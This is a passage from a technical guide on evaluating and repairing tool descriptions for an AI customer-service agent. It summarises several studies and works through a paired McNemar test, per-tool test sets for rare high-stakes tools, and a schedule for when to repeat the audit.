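The median gain in completed tasks was 5.85 percentage points, and the median number of steps rose by 67 percent. The rise in steps is doubtful, because Qwen3-Next, the only model that Hasan and colleagues ran with both sets of descriptions, took fewer steps with the new ones. Differences between the two studies' setups may explain the rise for the other three models. The gain in completed tasks is more certain, because Qwen3-Next also improved.

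Hasan and colleagues also report that performance fell in 4 of 24 combinations of model and task type. Three of these falls were by a single task, which could easily be chance, but GLM-4.5 went from 15 to 10 of 55 web-search tasks. Longer descriptions weren't always better. GPT-4.1 completed 57.5 percent of financial tasks with the full descriptions and 67.5 percent with only the purpose and guidelines. One generated "limitation" was a vague remark about a contradiction in the tool's documentation, so a person should read generated text before the shop uses it.

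Ravichandran and colleagues provide stronger evidence that a rewrite can do harm, because they ran each test task 30 times with the old tools and 30 times with the new ones. In their system, AT-AT, a coding agent reads recorded runs and edits the tools. The table gives results for GPT-4.1 in simulated telecom support.

| Change to the tools | Tasks completed | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5% | $0.100 |
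| AT-AT, descriptions and code | 36.8% | $0.099 |
| AT-AT, descriptions only | 31.2% | $0.286 |
| DRAFT, an earlier rewriting method | 25.6% | $0.126 |

The gain from editing descriptions and code and the loss from DRAFT were too large to put down to chance, but the small gain from editing descriptions alone could be due to chance. Ravichandran and colleagues used a simplified DRAFT that made one pass over old runs, so the full method may do better. They suspect that some of the cost differences come from how often the provider could reuse cached prompts.

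AT-AT also edited descriptions on three of Netflix's own MCP servers. On one server, the agent completed 8 of 11 test tasks after the edits, up from 6. The number of completed tasks didn't change on the other two. On one of those two, tool errors fell from 73 to 37 but the agent still completed none of the five tasks, so an auditor who counted only errors would have reported a successful repair.

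Rewriting a description doesn't have to take much work. In *A Single Rewrite Suffices*, Zhou, Alqudah and colleagues (2026) studied a Microsoft chat agent that chooses among nine skills, which work much like tools. They gave a language model a skill's description and the requests the agent had misrouted, and had it rewrite the description once. Average F1 was 79.2 percent with the rewritten descriptions and 79.4 percent with descriptions that people had tuned, a difference well within the variation between runs. Tuning one skill by hand took 120 minutes, while an automated process with repeated rewrites took 3.8 minutes.

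When the model wrote descriptions without seeing any misrouted requests, F1 fell by 0.8 to 1.4 points on fixed lists of 3 to 15 tools but rose by 1.5 to 2.1 points when a search picked the candidates from about 16,000 tools. The shop should therefore test a rewrite with the same setup its agent uses, whether that is a fixed list or a search.

Zhou and colleagues also argue that rewording descriptions can't separate two skills whose jobs really overlap, so developers should change the jobs. This is plausible, but their evidence is weak. For the two skills they cite, the agent did slightly better in their main results with the new descriptions than with the hand-tuned ones.

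### A paired test on 400 requests

To check a repair, the auditor runs the same stored requests through the old and new versions, with simulated tools, and compares the outcomes request by request. Here is an invented result for new search keywords on `issue_refund`.

| | Right after the repair | Wrong after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 288 | 12 |
| Wrong before | 36 | 64 |

The success rate rises from 75 to 81 percent. The repair rescues 36 requests and breaks 12, for a net gain of 24 requests, or 6 percentage points. The other 352 requests have the same outcome either way and don't help to decide whether the gain is real. If the repair made no difference, the 48 changes should split about evenly between rescued and broken. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

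```
statistic = (rescued - broken)^2 / (rescued + broken)
          = (36 - 12)^2 / 48
          = 12
```

Chance alone would produce a value this high about once in 2,000 tests. If the auditor had treated the two success rates as coming from unrelated sets of requests, the evidence would have looked much weaker, with chance producing such a result about once in 25 tests.

The auditor has to run the old version again rather than take its results from the log, because some recorded failures happened by chance. This matters most if the auditor picked the requests because they had failed. The test requests should also differ from the ones that guided the repair.

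If the auditor runs each request several times, the repeats don't count as separate requests, so McNemar's formula no longer applies to the raw counts. Ravichandran and colleagues use a paired permutation test instead. For each request, the auditor calculates the difference between the two versions' success rates. Software then randomly swaps the "old" and "new" labels within requests, thousands of times, and counts how often the average difference is at least as large as the real one.

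### The twelve broken requests

A gain of 6 points isn't enough to decide whether the shop should adopt the repair, because the 12 new failures may be worse than the 36 old ones. The auditor reruns each of those 12 cases ten times with each version. Suppose five cases fail about equally often with both versions. The repair probably didn't cause those failures. The other seven fail almost every time with the new version and rarely with the old one.

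In all seven, the customer is asking about a refund that the shop has already issued. The new keywords push `issue_refund` above `get_refund_status` and, in two cases, the assistant pays the customer again. The shop could remove the keyword that matches these questions, or add to the description of `issue_refund` that it isn't for checking an earlier refund. It then has to repeat the test on all 400 requests, and on some fresh ones, because the repair was based on results from the original set.

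### Rare tools with high stakes

Suppose the shop has a tool called `block_account` for customers who report that someone else is ordering in their name, and one request in 1,000 needs it. A random sample of 400 requests would include at least one of these only about a third of the time. If a repair made the tool impossible to find, the overall success rate would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points.

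The shop should therefore write a set of test requests for each such tool and report each tool's results separately. If the assistant passes all 60 tests for `block_account`, the shop can be 95 percent confident that its success rate with that tool is at least about 95 percent. Each set should also include similar requests that don't call for the tool, such as one from a customer who has forgotten a password.

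*Command Line*'s examples of rare, high-stakes tasks are replacing a credential and recovering a failed deployment. Foundry's automatic pinning favours the tools each user calls most, so a developer has to pin the tools for these tasks by hand. Pinning prevents a retrieval miss, but the model can still choose another tool.

### When to repeat the audit

| Change | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| New tool | The search test on all stored requests, then the choice wherever the shortlist changed |
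| Edited definition | The same, even if only a parameter name changed |
| New index or search settings | The same |
| New model | Everything, including the queries the model writes |
| Shift in requests | A fresh sample with new reference answers |

A new tool can take requests from an existing one both when the search runs and when the agent chooses. If the search returns five tools and the new one ranks third, the tool that used to rank fifth drops off the shortlist. With BM25, a new definition that contains "refund" also makes that word slightly less rare, so the word adds less to every tool's score.

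If both tools reach the shortlist, the agent may choose the one with the better description. In tests reported in *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a server whose description met the paper's quality standard was chosen over equivalent servers 72 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for an even split.

An edit that looks purely technical can also shift requests between tools, as renaming the email parameter did in the test by Li and colleagues.

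Switching models can undo a repair. Lu and colleagues added or removed 17 kinds of information in tool descriptions, one at a time, and compared GPT-4o, GLM-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on data-analysis tasks. For 12 of the 17, the direction of the effect differed between models. For example, removing the labels on optional parameters lowered the success rates of GPT-4o and GLM-5 but raised Haiku's by 7.5 percentage points. Many of the effects were small, so some of these reversals may be due to chance. Still, the shop should repeat the paired test on its earlier repairs before it switches models. In Foundry, it can test a new toolbox version at a separate address before making it the default.

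Stored requests also go out of date even if the shop doesn't change its software. If it starts selling abroad, customers will ask about customs charges, and a test set from last year won't contain any such requests. The auditor can watch for this by comparing recent requests with the stored ones each month and checking whether the assistant is passing more customers to staff.
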